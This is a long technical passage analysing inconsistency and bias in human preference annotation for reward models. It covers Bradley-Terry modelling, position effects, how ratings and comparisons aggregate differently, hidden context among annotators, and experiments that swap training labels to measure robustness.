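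Two halves of the data can produce similar scores even if annotators match their own earlier answers only slightly more often than chance. Suppose annotators chose at random in every comparison of unmarked advertisements, with probabilities set only by the four position scores. They would prefer the late position to the end position 56% of the time, whatever the conversation. Leaving out ties, an annotator who repeated her comparisons would match her earlier answers about 54% of the time. Yet the scores from the two halves would have a correlation of about 0.95, because each half contains 774 comparisons.

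A reliability of 0.97 is therefore about what near-random individual choices would produce. Perfectly consistent annotators could equally produce it if they preferred the late position in some conversations and the end position in others. Ai and colleagues don't claim otherwise. They say that their figures show that the aggregate signal is reproducible, and that the figures don't set a ceiling on human performance.

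The averages of Kiritchenko and Mohammad's word ratings were highly reliable, although individual workers often changed their rating of a term. Many of those changes may have been small, because the scale had nine points.

A company choosing where to advertise needs only the average answer, so it matters little if individuals change theirs. A reward model usually has a harder task because it has to score particular responses to particular prompts, often with one to five judgments on each pair. It can combine what it learns from similar pairs, but it can't average out a mistake about a quality that appears in only one pair.

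### Noise, construction and real change

An annotator who gives a different answer when asked again may have made a random error, formed a new preference from whatever she noticed the second time, or changed her mind for a good reason. These explanations predict different patterns, which can be checked against some of the evidence.

Flips caused by random error should occur mostly on close calls and go in both directions equally often. The ten participants' lower repeat rate on slight preferences fits this, as do the scores for the two app requests, where individual changes cancelled out. Random error is a weaker explanation for changes in strong preferences. On 12 of the 46 pairs where participants had first called one response "much better", they no longer favoured it three days later. Even a move to "about the same" is two steps on the five-point scale. Careless reading could explain these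 changes, but only if it affected about a quarter of the strongest judgments on at least one of the two days.

If people construct their preferences, flips should follow changes in what draws their attention. The 15-point drop between the two reactor requests is the clearest example here, because a change in wording moved the group in one direction. Annotation often allows this, because people combine several qualities into one answer without a rule for weighing them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight annotators to rate the similarity of pairs of responses, first overall and later separately for meaning and form. Overall similarity depended mainly on meaning (a correlation of 0.71 with form held constant) but also on form (0.33 with meaning held constant). If an annotator pays more attention to layout on Tuesday than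 she did on Saturday, her overall answer can change even though her opinions of the content and the layout haven't.

Experts can also be inconsistent when they repeat a task. In Shvets's study, one expert divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven labels, such as "contact" or "negotiation". The expert did this three times, five weeks to ten months apart. The boundaries between episodes were fairly stable, with a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of 0.47 to 0.73, but agreement on the labels was only 0.17 to 0.29. The expert had written the labelling scheme, so unfamiliarity with it can't be the reason.

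The changed labels followed a pattern in two of the three myths. The expert went through much the same sequence of labels both times but started each one a step earlier or later. These shifts occurred about twice as often as chance would produce. This is one reader interpreting ancient stories, so the result may not carry over to preferences. But it suggests that a person can find the same things in a text twice and judge them differently. For example, an annotator might notice the same factual error both times but treat it as serious only once.

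Researchers who treat every changed answer as an error can miss real changes in judgment. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers to their own questions, some of which had a deadline. One person had asked when to work on a presentation due the next day. If that person judged the same pair of answers again after the presentation, they would know whether the plan had worked, and a different choice could be better informed than the first. Crowdworkers judging answers to strangers' questions have less chance to learn this way, but they can still learn the task, as the people who labelled attempts at social influence did.

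Making the first judgment can change an annotator's preference. Wu cites research in which people who received a face they hadn't chosen favoured it in later choices. If explaining or committing to a choice strengthens the preference for it, annotators who had to give reasons the first time will answer more consistently on the repeat than those who only clicked, even if their original preferences were no firmer.

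Comparing agreement over different intervals helps to distinguish real changes of view from random error. If people's views drift, agreement should fall steadily as the gap between judgments grows from three days to three months. If changed answers come from a fixed leaning plus random error, agreement should level off once people have forgotten their first answers. In Converse's interviews, agreement leveled off. The preference data has only the three-day interval, so it can't show whether agreement would keep falling.

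Noise is probably the largest cause of flips on close calls, since any annotator with a weak preference will sometimes choose the other response. There is less evidence for construction in preference data, but it matters more for training when the same cue affects many people. A developer who treats all flips as noise will expect extra annotators to fix them, but for a shift like the one between the two reactor requests, adding annotators would only produce a more precise estimate of the wrong answer.

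## Which effects survive averaging

The Bradley-Terry model can show why extra annotators would fix the unstable scores for the app requests but not the shift between the reactor requests. It sets the log-odds of choosing response A over response B (the logarithm of A's chance divided by B's) equal to the gap between their scores, r_A − r_B. A position effect and a format's tilt towards some feature of the responses each add a term:

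log-odds of A = (r_A − r_B) + b·s + t·(x_A − x_B)

Here b is the advantage of coming second, and s is 1 when A comes second and −1 when it comes first. The feature x could be length or polish, and t is the extra weight that the question format gives it. Annotators also make random errors in either direction. Swapping the order of the responses reverses the sign of b·s, so a position effect can cancel. The last term stays the same whoever judges the pair and whichever response comes first.

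### Random errors

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, describe annotation in two stages. An annotator first forms a preference, choosing A with probability p as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. Then something external, such as a distraction, reverses the recorded choice with probability ε. A's observed share of the choices is

p′ = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

and subtracting one half from both sides gives

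p′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

As long as ε is below one half, random errors move A's observed share toward 50% but not past it, so they can shrink A's lead but can't reverse it. At one half the records contain no information about which response is preferred, and above one half they favour the wrong response. The flip rate from repeated judgments differs from ε because it also includes the changes of mind that the Bradley-Terry model predicts on close calls.

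The table shows the score gap a reward model would learn for a single pair from unlimited data.

| True gap | Learned gap, 10% errors | Learned gap, 20% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 |

Errors shrink wide score gaps by the largest proportion. With a 10% error rate, no response can win more than 90% of its comparisons, so no learned gap can exceed 2.2. The shrunken gaps are also no longer additive. If three responses have true scores of 0, 2 and 4, the learned gap is 1.42 between neighbours but only 2.05 between the extremes, and no three scores can match all three gaps.

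Random errors don't change the order of the responses after averaging. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that when every pair appears equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit orders responses by their average share of wins. If errors flip each choice with probability ε < 1/2, an average share w becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)w, so the order stays the same.

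Errors increase the number of judgments needed for the same certainty. For a close pair, a 10% error rate raises that number by about 56%, and a 30% error rate raises it about sixfold. In a simulation for *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Bradley-Terry noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend seen without noise still held, but the results fit it less closely.

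Noisy annotators can also be described as less sensitive to differences in quality. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) divides every score gap by a "temperature". Doubling the temperature halves every gap, so an annotator who would have chosen the better response 90% of the time chooses it 75% of the time. A developer could undo this completely by also halving the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Random reversals are harder to undo because they shrink wide gaps more than narrow ones, so no single multiplier restores every gap.

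### Errors that depend on the pair

The argument so far assumes that errors are independent, equally likely on every pair and unrelated to what the responses contain. Errors are not independent if five annotators misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. They may also be more common on close calls, which could partly explain why the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their slight preferences less often than their strong ones.

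If annotators make errors on 30% of pairs with a true gap of 0.5 and on 5% of pairs with a gap of 4, the learned gaps are 0.20 and 2.65. The order stays the same because a wider true gap always produces a larger share of wins. But the wide gap is now about 13 times the narrow one instead of eight times, so subtle differences in quality count for less in training than they should. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects for random errors on average. If errors concentrate on close calls, a correction based on one overall rate overcorrects clear pairs and undercorrects close ones.

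Removing wrong labels one by one is also least effective on close calls. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) calculated how reliably a reversed label can be told from a correct one, given a single annotation and the true scores. If both kinds are equally common, the best possible guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + exp(|d|)), where d is the true gap between the two scores. That is 1.8% for a gap of 4, 27% for a gap of 1 and 45% for a gap of 0.2. When two responses are nearly equal, votes for the slightly worse one are common even without an error, so such a vote is almost no evidence of one.

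Errors can reorder responses if they depend on a feature of the text. Xu and colleagues let the error rate vary with length, among other things, because earlier research suggests that longer responses are more tiring to judge. For example, people might compare a long answer, a short answer and a poor answer in pairs, making errors 30% of the time in each pair that includes the long answer and never in the other pair.

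| Comparison | True share | Recorded share |
|---|---|---|
| Long answer beats poor answer | 85% | 64% |
| Long answer beats short answer | 59% | 53% |
| Short answer beats poor answer | 80% | 80% |

The long answer is the best of the three and is still chosen more often in both of its comparisons. But its average win rate is now 59%, against 63% for the short answer, so the reward model gives the short answer the higher score. The long answer scored lower because annotators made more mistakes when they read it, not because they preferred shorter answers.

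Some real inconsistency also shifts ratings in one direction. In the PluriHarms ratings of harmful requests, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators scored requests 13 points lower out of 100 than the more consistent half. Dropping the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. This is good evidence that inconsistent annotators add more than symmetric noise around everyone else's average. The consistent annotators weren't necessarily right, since they may have had a stricter standard of harm. Annotators who score almost everything near one end of the scale also have less room to be inconsistent.

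### Position effects

Public leaderboards often use the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. If a habit of favouring the second response caused the whole HelpSteer2 gap, b would be 0.13, or about 23 Elo points. A system always shown second would then keep a 23-point lead over an equally good rival, no matter how many votes it received.

Although b is constant, it changes the chance of winning most when the two responses are nearly equal. It raises a response's chance from 50% to 53.3% when the two are equal, but only from 95.3% to 95.8% when the true gap is 3. This fits the HelpSteer2 data, where most of the tilt came from pairs in which annotators graded one response "slightly better".

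Randomising the order almost eliminates the effect of position. Suppose A is one point better than B. When A comes second, the effective gap is 1.13 and A wins 75.6% of the time. When A comes first, the gap is 0.87 and A wins 70.5% of the time. The average is 73.0%, compared with 73.1% if position had no effect. The learned gap is therefore 0.996 instead of 1.

A larger position effect leaves more distortion after averaging. If b were 1, A would win 88.1% of comparisons when shown second and 50% when shown first. The average of 69.0% corresponds to a gap of 0.80, so randomising the order shrinks the measured gap by a fifth, from 1 to 0.80. The ranking of the two responses stays correct, because the average is above 50% whenever A is truly better. The randomisation also has to be balanced. A system shown second in 60% of its comparisons keeps about a fifth of the advantage from that position,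 or roughly 5 Elo points when b is 0.13.

An unbalanced order can do more harm to a reward model than to a leaderboard, because the reward model scores a response without any record of where it appeared. If annotators favour second responses and one language model wrote most of them, the phrases and layouts it uses most will predict winning, and training will raise the scores of responses that contain them. The position effect then becomes a bias towards that model's style, which also affects the scores of responses that annotators never judged.

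### Tilts that annotators share

The Bradley-Terry model suits contests in which results are random but each player's ability is fixed, which is how *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) describes the original formula's setting. A question format that changes which qualities people notice changes the "abilities" themselves of the responses being compared.

Suppose annotators value a response as a weighted sum of its polish and depth. Hsee's experiments suggest that easily noticed flaws count for more when people see one option alone, so let the weights be 2 for polish and 0.5 for depth in ratings, and 1 for each in comparisons. If response A has a polish of 2 and a depth of 1, and response B has a polish of 1 and a depth of 3, then A is worth 4.5 and B 3.5 in ratings, but A is worth 3 and B 4 in comparisons.

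Suppose each rater's two scores favour A with probability 73%, the Bradley-Terry probability for a gap of 1, and each comparer picks B with the same probability. The table shows how often the two formats would then produce opposite majority verdicts. The last column shows how often this would happen by chance alone if both formats used the same weights.

| Annotators per format | Opposite winners, different weights | Opposite winners, same weights |
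|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 39% |
| 5 | 78% | 22% |
| 25 | 99% | 1% |

With one annotator per format, it is hard to tell whether two formats disagree because of chance or because of the weights. Adding annotators makes the formats agree if the cause is chance, but makes them contradict each other almost every time if the cause is the weights. Researchers could therefore look for the cause by using larger groups. Bansal's decided pairs, for example, had a 34% reversal rate with groups of three. As the groups grow, a rate like that should fall if it is mostly noise, and otherwise settle at the share of real reversals.

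Averaging cancels out annotators' individual quirks but not the bias they share. If annotators' biases have mean t and standard deviation s, the typical error after averaging n annotators is the square root of t² + s²/n. With t at 0.3 and s at 1, the error is 0.54 for five annotators and 0.32 for a hundred, and adding more annotators can't bring it below 0.3.

Methods that look for bad labels can worsen a bias that most annotators share. Luo and colleagues' method first trains on all the labels, then gives less weight to those that strongly contradict the result, and can even reverse them. They prove that it recovers the true direction of people's preferences even when a fixed share of labels is wrong, but only if the first round of training already points the right way and the true score gaps are large enough. When a format pushes most annotators towards polished answers, the first round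 learns that bias, and the method may then discount or reverse the labels of annotators who resisted it.

Researchers can't detect the tilt using data from one format, because the reward model fits r_A − r_B and t·(x_A − x_B) as one number. To separate them, researchers need judgments of the same responses in a second format, and even then they learn only how the formats differ, not which one has the right weights. The clearest measured example among judgments of model responses is the "Sponsored" label, which moved one gap by about 0.6 points. Nobody has estimated how switching from ratings to comparisons changes the weight on each quality.

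### Two voting rules

Ratings and comparisons can produce opposite winners even if every annotator is consistent. Suppose three people rate responses A and B from 1 to 7, and each would always choose the one they rated higher. If two of them give A a 5 and B a 4, and the third gives A a 1 and B a 7, then A wins the comparison two to one, but B has the higher average rating, 5 to about 3.7.

| Annotator | Rating of A | Rating of B | Choice |
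|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 4 | A |
| Second | 5 | 4 | A |
| Third | 1 | 7 | B |
| Combined | 3.67 on average | 5 on average | A, by two votes to one |

If a developer collected data from many annotators in these proportions, training with the Bradley-Terry loss would score A 0.69 points above B. Regression would score B 1.33 points above A, because it learns the average rating. The two formats would rank A and B in opposite orders even though each annotator preferred the same response in both.

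Economists call the first method ordinal aggregation, because it uses only the order of each person's preferences, and the second cardinal aggregation, because it also uses their strength. A developer who chooses a question format therefore also chooses a voting rule. Bansal and colleagues averaged the ratings but took the majority of the comparisons, so the difference in voting rule alone could explain some of the cases where the two formats picked opposite winners. Zhao's team avoided this problem by converting each expert's ratings into preferences before combining them across experts.

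It isn't obvious which rule is better here. The average rating favours B only because the third annotator's scores are six points apart. If she had given A a 3 and B a 5, the averages would be equal. Her 1 and 7 might mean that A would do her real harm, or that she likes to use the whole scale. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) describes the same trade-off between thumbs-up ratings, which can mean different things to different evaluators, and comparisons, which are unambiguous but only relative.

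Goldberger and Rudi assume that each item has one underlying value and that ratings and comparisons are two coarse ways of observing it. If so, it makes sense to combine them, using ratings to find the good items cheaply and then comparisons to rank the best ones. In the example above, no single value can explain all three people's answers, so a developer who mixed the formats would also be mixing two ways of settling their disagreement.

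Collecting more comparisons doesn't always recover the average. Suppose half of the annotators value response B three points above response A and the other half value it one point below, so B is better by one point on average. If half instead value B one point above A and the other half value it three points below, B is worse by one point on average. The comparisons split 50–50 in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that no method can always recover the average from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

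### Unrecorded differences between annotators

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the judgments but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator was, which goal she was judging by and how she interpreted the instructions. Random error is a special case. If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to the value of every response, then under mild conditions preference learning still ranks the responses by their average value.

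The order of responses can change when hidden context affects some of them differently from others. Suppose a team forgets to record which version of its guidelines each annotator used. The annotators compare three responses to the tenant who wants to withhold rent. The "bold letter" falsely tells his landlord that withholding rent is legal everywhere. The "cautious letter" only asks for repairs. The third response has no letter and refers him to an advice service.

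| Share of annotators | Their guidelines | Their order |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Helpfulness first | Bold letter, cautious letter, advice |
| 30% | Truthfulness first | Cautious letter, advice, bold letter |
| 10% | Truthfulness first | Advice, cautious letter, bold letter |

The bold letter beats each of the others 60% to 40%, and the cautious letter beats the advice 90% to 10%. If annotators judge every pair equally often, the bold letter wins 60% of its comparisons, the cautious letter 65% and the advice 25%. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore gives the cautious letter the highest score, about 0.15 above the bold one, although most annotators prefer the bold letter to either alternative. These proportions match an example in Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof, in which the option that loses first place also has the highest average value.

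Ordering options by their average share of wins is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out, the Borda count can fail to rank first an option that beats every other one head to head. The bold letter is such an option. This result may be welcome here, since the bold letter could get the tenant evicted, but the developer didn't choose it. If the team had collected no comparisons with the advice response, the bold letter would have scored 0.41 points above the cautious one.

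The winner can therefore depend on which other responses annotators saw. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show the same for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In their example, two equally large groups of annotators compare three responses. Raising the third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses DPO's ranking of the other two, even with unlimited data.

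Their example also shows that noise can do more harm than it seemed to earlier. When all three responses are sampled equally often, doubling the temperature of everyone's choices reverses the order of the first two. Adding this kind of noise preserves the order when annotators share one set of values, but may not when their values differ.

In another example, one group strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones and a third slightly prefers medium-length ones. DPO favours the medium length, even though it has the lowest average value. The medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons, so the example is better evidence that the effect exists than that it is large.

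The Borda count also rewards strategic answers. If the annotators who favour the bold letter falsely said they preferred the advice over the cautious letter, the cautious letter's average share would fall from 65% to 35%, and the bold letter would come first. Paid annotators following guidelines have little reason to do this, but users who vote on a public site might.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a case of hidden context by training a reward model on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, without recording which type each label was. On prompts meant to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, the model scored the harmful response above the safe one 25.1% of the time, compared with 52.4% for models trained on helpfulness alone and 3.7% for models trained on harmlessness alone.

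The analogy with elections has limits. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites an argument by Dai and Fleisig that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can write endlessly many responses and changes while developers are still collecting data. Training a reward model on one response also changes its scores for similar responses, so it won't reproduce the Borda count exactly for each prompt.

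Shares of wins also can't show which groups of annotators produced them. The percentages for the three letters would not change if 50% of annotators put the bold letter first, the cautious one second and the advice last, 10% swapped the last two, and 40% put the cautious letter first and the bold one last. Rankings of all three responses would show the difference, and so would a record of each annotator's guidelines. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, criticise the reliance on two-way comparisons and argue for "ternary" preferences. Shirali and colleagues find that even a little information about annotators helps, since DPO can partly correct for their differences if each comparison comes with a second one by the same person.

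## How far the aggregated reward shifts

Question format affects users only if a reward model learns the difference it makes and the language model then gives different answers. To test for this, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, used each to choose responses, and had people judge them.

### Choosing among 64 responses

The team's 6,000 human judgments were too few to train on, so it used GPT-3.5 to label the training data. GPT-3.5 produced 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons of Alpaca-7B's responses to 5,200 instructions. Alpaca-7B then wrote 64 responses to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest.

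Crowdworkers compared these picks with responses from DaVinci-003, a stronger OpenAI model, and a tie counted as half a win. The win rate was 33.9% for randomly chosen Alpaca-7B responses, 39.2% for those picked using the reward model trained on ratings, and 45.1% for those picked using the one trained on comparisons.

On the Bradley-Terry scale, these gains are about 0.23 and 0.47 points. The 0.24-point difference is about twice the HelpSteer2 tilt towards the second response and less than half the effect of the "Sponsored" label. The estimate is imprecise because only one worker judged each pair. Two equally good reward models would differ by 5.9 percentage points or more by chance about one time in twenty.

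The comparison-trained model's advantage disappeared when crowdworkers rated responses from 1 to 7 and the higher rating won. The ratings-trained model gained 5 points over a random pick, and the comparison-trained one gained 4.3. Bansal and colleagues use the term "evaluation inconsistency" for the way judging in one format favours the reward model trained in that format. The human ratings are weak evidence for it, since a 0.7-point difference is well within chance. The pattern is clearer in the team's other experiments, where GPT-3.5 was the judge. The table gives the comparison-trained model's lead over the ratings-trained one, in percentage points of win rate against DaVinci-003.

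| Experiment | Judge | Lead when judged by comparisons | Lead when judged by ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64, reward models built on Alpaca-7B | People | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| Best of 64, reward models built on the smaller RoBERTa-Large | GPT-3.5 | +3.4 | −5.7 |
| The same, with ratings converted to comparisons before training | GPT-3.5 | +2.3 | −4.0 |
| Alpaca-7B fine-tuned on the reward models' picks | GPT-3.5 | +1.3 | −1.0 |

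Random mistakes in the training labels can't explain why all four rows have the same signs, because those mistakes wouldn't recur in the judging. GPT-3.5 probably weighs qualities differently in the two formats, and the reward models learned the difference. But a reward model that learns to predict GPT-3.5's ratings should pick responses that GPT-3.5 rates highly. The last three rows therefore mostly confirm that GPT-3.5's ratings and comparisons differ in a stable way. The first row is a harder test, because the people who judged the responses hadn't supplied the labels.

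In the third row, both models used the Bradley-Terry loss, to separate the effect of the labels from that of the loss. The team first turned the ratings into comparisons and dropped the ties, which were 57.4% of pairs. The swing between the two ways of judging narrowed from 9.1 points to 6.3, so most of it seems to come from the labels. But each win rate has a margin of error of several points, so even the narrowing could be chance.

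The last row is closest to how developers use a reward. The team fine-tuned Alpaca-7B on 5,000 responses that a reward model had picked, then sampled one response per new instruction. The gap shrank to about a point in either direction, which could easily be due to chance.

The two win rates are also on different scales, because ratings produce more ties and each tie moves a win rate closer to 50%. GPT-3.5 gave the plain Alpaca-7B a win rate of 36.9% by comparisons and 41.9% by ratings. But if ties fully explained the human results, rating should have shrunk both reward models' gains. It shrank the comparison-trained model's gain from 11.2 points to 4.3 and barely changed the other's (5.3 to 5), although the errors are large enough that both gains could have shrunk by the same proportion.

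The comparisons also went through a quality check that the ratings didn't. The team asked GPT-3.5 to compare each pair twice, once with the responses in each order, and recorded a tie if its answer changed. Training skipped the ties, which were about 47% of the pairs. The comparison-trained model therefore learned from roughly 24,600 pairs on which GPT-3.5 had given the same answer twice, while the ratings-trained model learned from single, unchecked scores. This could explain some of the comparison-trained model's lead among human judges, even if the two formats measured the same thing.

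### Matched human labels

In Wang and colleagues' study, which used human labels, the best reward model trained on ratings scored 93.0 on RewardBench, and the best one trained on comparisons scored 92.7. With 2,985 test pairs, the benchmark has a sampling error of about half a point, so the gap is too small to show which model is better.

Two models with similar accuracy can still disagree on many pairs. If one is wrong on 7.0% of pairs and the other on 7.3%, they could disagree on anywhere from 0.3% to 14.3% of them, depending on how many mistakes they share. The scores by category are more informative. RewardBench tests whether a model can tell a good chat answer from a bad one (Chat), a great one from a good one (Chat-Hard), a refusal from compliance with an unsafe request (Safety), and a correct solution from an incorrect one in mathematics and code (Reasoning).

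| Training data and loss | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, regression | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Comparisons with strength, scaled loss | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Ratings first, then comparisons with strength, extrapolated | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

The ratings model and the scaled comparison model score within 1.4 points of each other in every category. The winner-only model scores about four points below the ratings model on Chat-Hard and Safety and two points above it on Reasoning. Knowing the winner may be enough when one answer is right and the other wrong, while the strength of the preference matters more when answers differ by degree. Each model was tuned separately, which could explain part of the pattern.

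Adding comparisons to the ratings improved the model only with the scaled loss, which made good use of preference strength. The regular loss lowered the score to 92.7, and the margin loss left it at 93.0. The model in the table's last row averages 94.1 after an added step called ExPO, which takes the change in parameters between the ratings model and the combined one and extends it by a factor of 1.52. The team chose that factor after trying 28 values, so part of the extra 0.4 points may come from the search.

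RewardBench tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, so Bansal's pattern would predict an advantage for the comparison-trained model. It had none, perhaps because the same annotators gave both kinds of label in one sitting. A rival reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, did show a different kind of advantage. It scored within 2.2 points of Wang and colleagues' best model on the Chat-Hard pairs judged by humans, but led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on those judged by GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the rival's training data included GPT-4's judgments. If so, a benchmark score can depend on whether the same judge supplied the training labels and the test answers.

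A format that suits annotators may not suit the reward model trained on their judgments. When the team trained a model to read both responses and write an argument for the better one, as annotators had done, it scored 88.1. A version that only named the winner scored 90.0, still below every model that rated one response at a time. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing is harder for a model because it has to assess two responses and then weigh them against each other.

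Developers can also collect ratings and convert them to comparisons afterwards. Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that converted ratings trained comparatively weak Bradley-Terry models, and they attribute this to annotators giving equal scores to responses they would have ranked differently. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) converted each scientist's ratings of five hypotheses into comparisons and trained reward models on them. Because one person rated all five, a strict rater and a lenient one can produce the same comparisons, which avoids a weakness of Bansal's ratings.

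Differences in the reward model can matter less than how developers use it. Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with two algorithms, using their reward model that scored 94.1 on RewardBench. On Arena Hard, the language model scored 55.7 before training, 58.6 after PPO and 85.0 after REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that was better at raising the reward. The 26-point gap between the algorithms is much larger than the differences between label formats, although the measures aren't comparable. A stronger optimiser pushes the language model further towards responses that the reward model scores highly, so two reward models with equal RewardBench scores could still lead to different answers.

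### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu tested the damage directly by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. Wu left the labels on the 8,552 test pairs unchanged. Each version was used to train two models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion). Wu repeated the training from five random starts for DeBERTa and three for Gemma-2-2B.

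| Training labels swapped | Fall in test accuracy, smaller model | Test pairs where its choice differs from the clean model's |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11.3% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20.4% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 43.7% |

Accuracy was about 67% without swaps, so a developer watching only that number would hardly notice 10% corruption. The last column overstates the effect of the swaps, because two models trained without swaps from different random starts would also disagree on some pairs.

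The margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses, shrank much faster. Wu fitted a curve and estimated that swapping 16.3% of labels halves the margin for the smaller model, and swapping 32.6% halves it for the larger one. A smaller margin weakens the reward in PPO but doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more corruption, which would help developers, whose reward models often have 7 to 70 billion parameters. But two models with different designs and training settings are weak evidence for a trend. The larger model's threshold of 32.6% is also higher than the theory of random errors predicts. With unlimited data, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that swapping 25% of the labels would halve a very small reward gap, and swapping about 10% would halve a gap of 4. Something besides the labels,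 such as the training procedure or the fitted curve, probably contributed to the high threshold.

Swapping labels also made the scores depend more on length. The correlation between a response's length and its score was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.29 with 30% swapped. With unlimited data, random errors don't change the ranking, but a model with limited data may lose subtle signals first and keep the easy ones. With 50% swapped, the rank correlation with length was 0.39. The labels contain no information at that point, so this ordering must have come from the model rather than the annotators' choices.

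Wu also swapped 30% of the labels, choosing the pairs by margin. Swapping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while swapping those with the largest left it mostly intact. The smaller model's choices differed from the clean model's on 40% of test pairs after the small-margin swaps and 23% after the large-margin swaps. Wu concludes that errors on close calls, where people are least sure, do the most harm.

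This result is hard to reconcile with the loss function. If a model scores A four points above B but B is labelled as preferred, the loss is 4.02 and training pushes strongly in the wrong direction. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69 with either label. Reversing clear cases should therefore do more damage than reversing close ones. Wu defines the margin as the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, but doesn't state which model's scores sorted the pairs. If the pairs were sorted by that definition, those with the smallest margins would include some where the model's scores contradicted the annotator's label, and swapping those labels would have made them match the model's ranking. Both models showed the pattern, so it probably isn't an accident of one training run, but it needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

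The selective swap also reversed more labels than human error would. It reversed every label in the closest 30% of pairs, whereas annotators who guess would reverse about half of them. Even annotators who habitually picked the second response would reverse labels only in pairs where the preferred response came first.

Wu tested how corruption affects the answers users receive by generating 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and having each corrupted reward model of one architecture choose among them. The clean reward model then scored the choices. Selection by a clean model improved the average score by 0.335, and this gain shrank progressively as corruption increased, disappearing at 50% swaps. The gradual decline is more useful to know than the endpoint, which was inevitable because a reward model trained on random labels can't choose better than chance. However, the scores may be skewed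 because the clean model shares the biases of HH-RLHF, including some preference for length.

As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 64, the highest reward score rose even when the reward model was trained on 50% swapped labels. The highest score usually rises with more candidates, even if the scores are unrelated to quality. A rising reward during best-of-n is therefore no evidence that the responses are improving.

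### Dropping inconsistent annotators

Developers can try to reduce such damage by removing unreliable annotators. In Ghafouri and colleagues' study, simulating this step changed 18.6% of harm verdicts. Whether the new verdicts are better depends on what made the removed annotators inconsistent.

The team measured inconsistency by how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme, rather than by repeated judgments. Three language models sorted the requests into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and the team kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each annotator with at least five ratings in a theme, they divided the variance of those ratings by the variance expected from the same number of requests drawn at random from everything that person rated. A ratio near 1 means that the annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as they do overall.

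Filtering annotators by this ratio can remove careful ones. Suppose one annotator gives every privacy request about 80 and every financial request about 20, while another gives 10 to a mild privacy question and 90 to a request for help with stalking. The first has a low ratio because she judges by topic, and the second has a high one because she notices differences within a topic. Removing the second would make the ratings more uniform within each topic, but not necessarily more accurate. Because the ratio divides by each person's overall variance, annotators don't get a low ratio just by using a narrow part of the scale.

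Annotators with high ratios were more permissive. The two halves' average harm ratings differed by 13.2 points, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and her average harm rating was −0.65. If the two halves gave equal numbers of ratings, dropping the less consistent half raises the full group's average by about 6.6 points, half the gap.

Guessing could lower some averages, since random scores on a 0-to-100 scale average 50. But the 14 requests for which Ghafouri and colleagues report average ratings have a mean of 55, so even someone who guessed every time would score them only about 5 points lower. Unless those requests are unusually mild, guessing alone is unlikely to produce a 13-point difference. Comparing the two groups on requests that most people consider harmless would test this directly. Guessers should score those requests higher than consistent annotators do, while permissive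 people should score them no higher.

Other evidence also suggests the filter removes a point of view as well as mistakes. The ratios were spread continuously, with no separate cluster of bad annotators, and most people's average ratio was below 1. Age, politics, education and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. *PluriHarms* (2026), which introduced the dataset, found that perceptions of harm depend on the person as well as the request, and that methods adapted to individuals predicted ratings better than a consensus did. Some of the disagreement is therefore stable enough to predict, which it wouldn't be if people were guessing.

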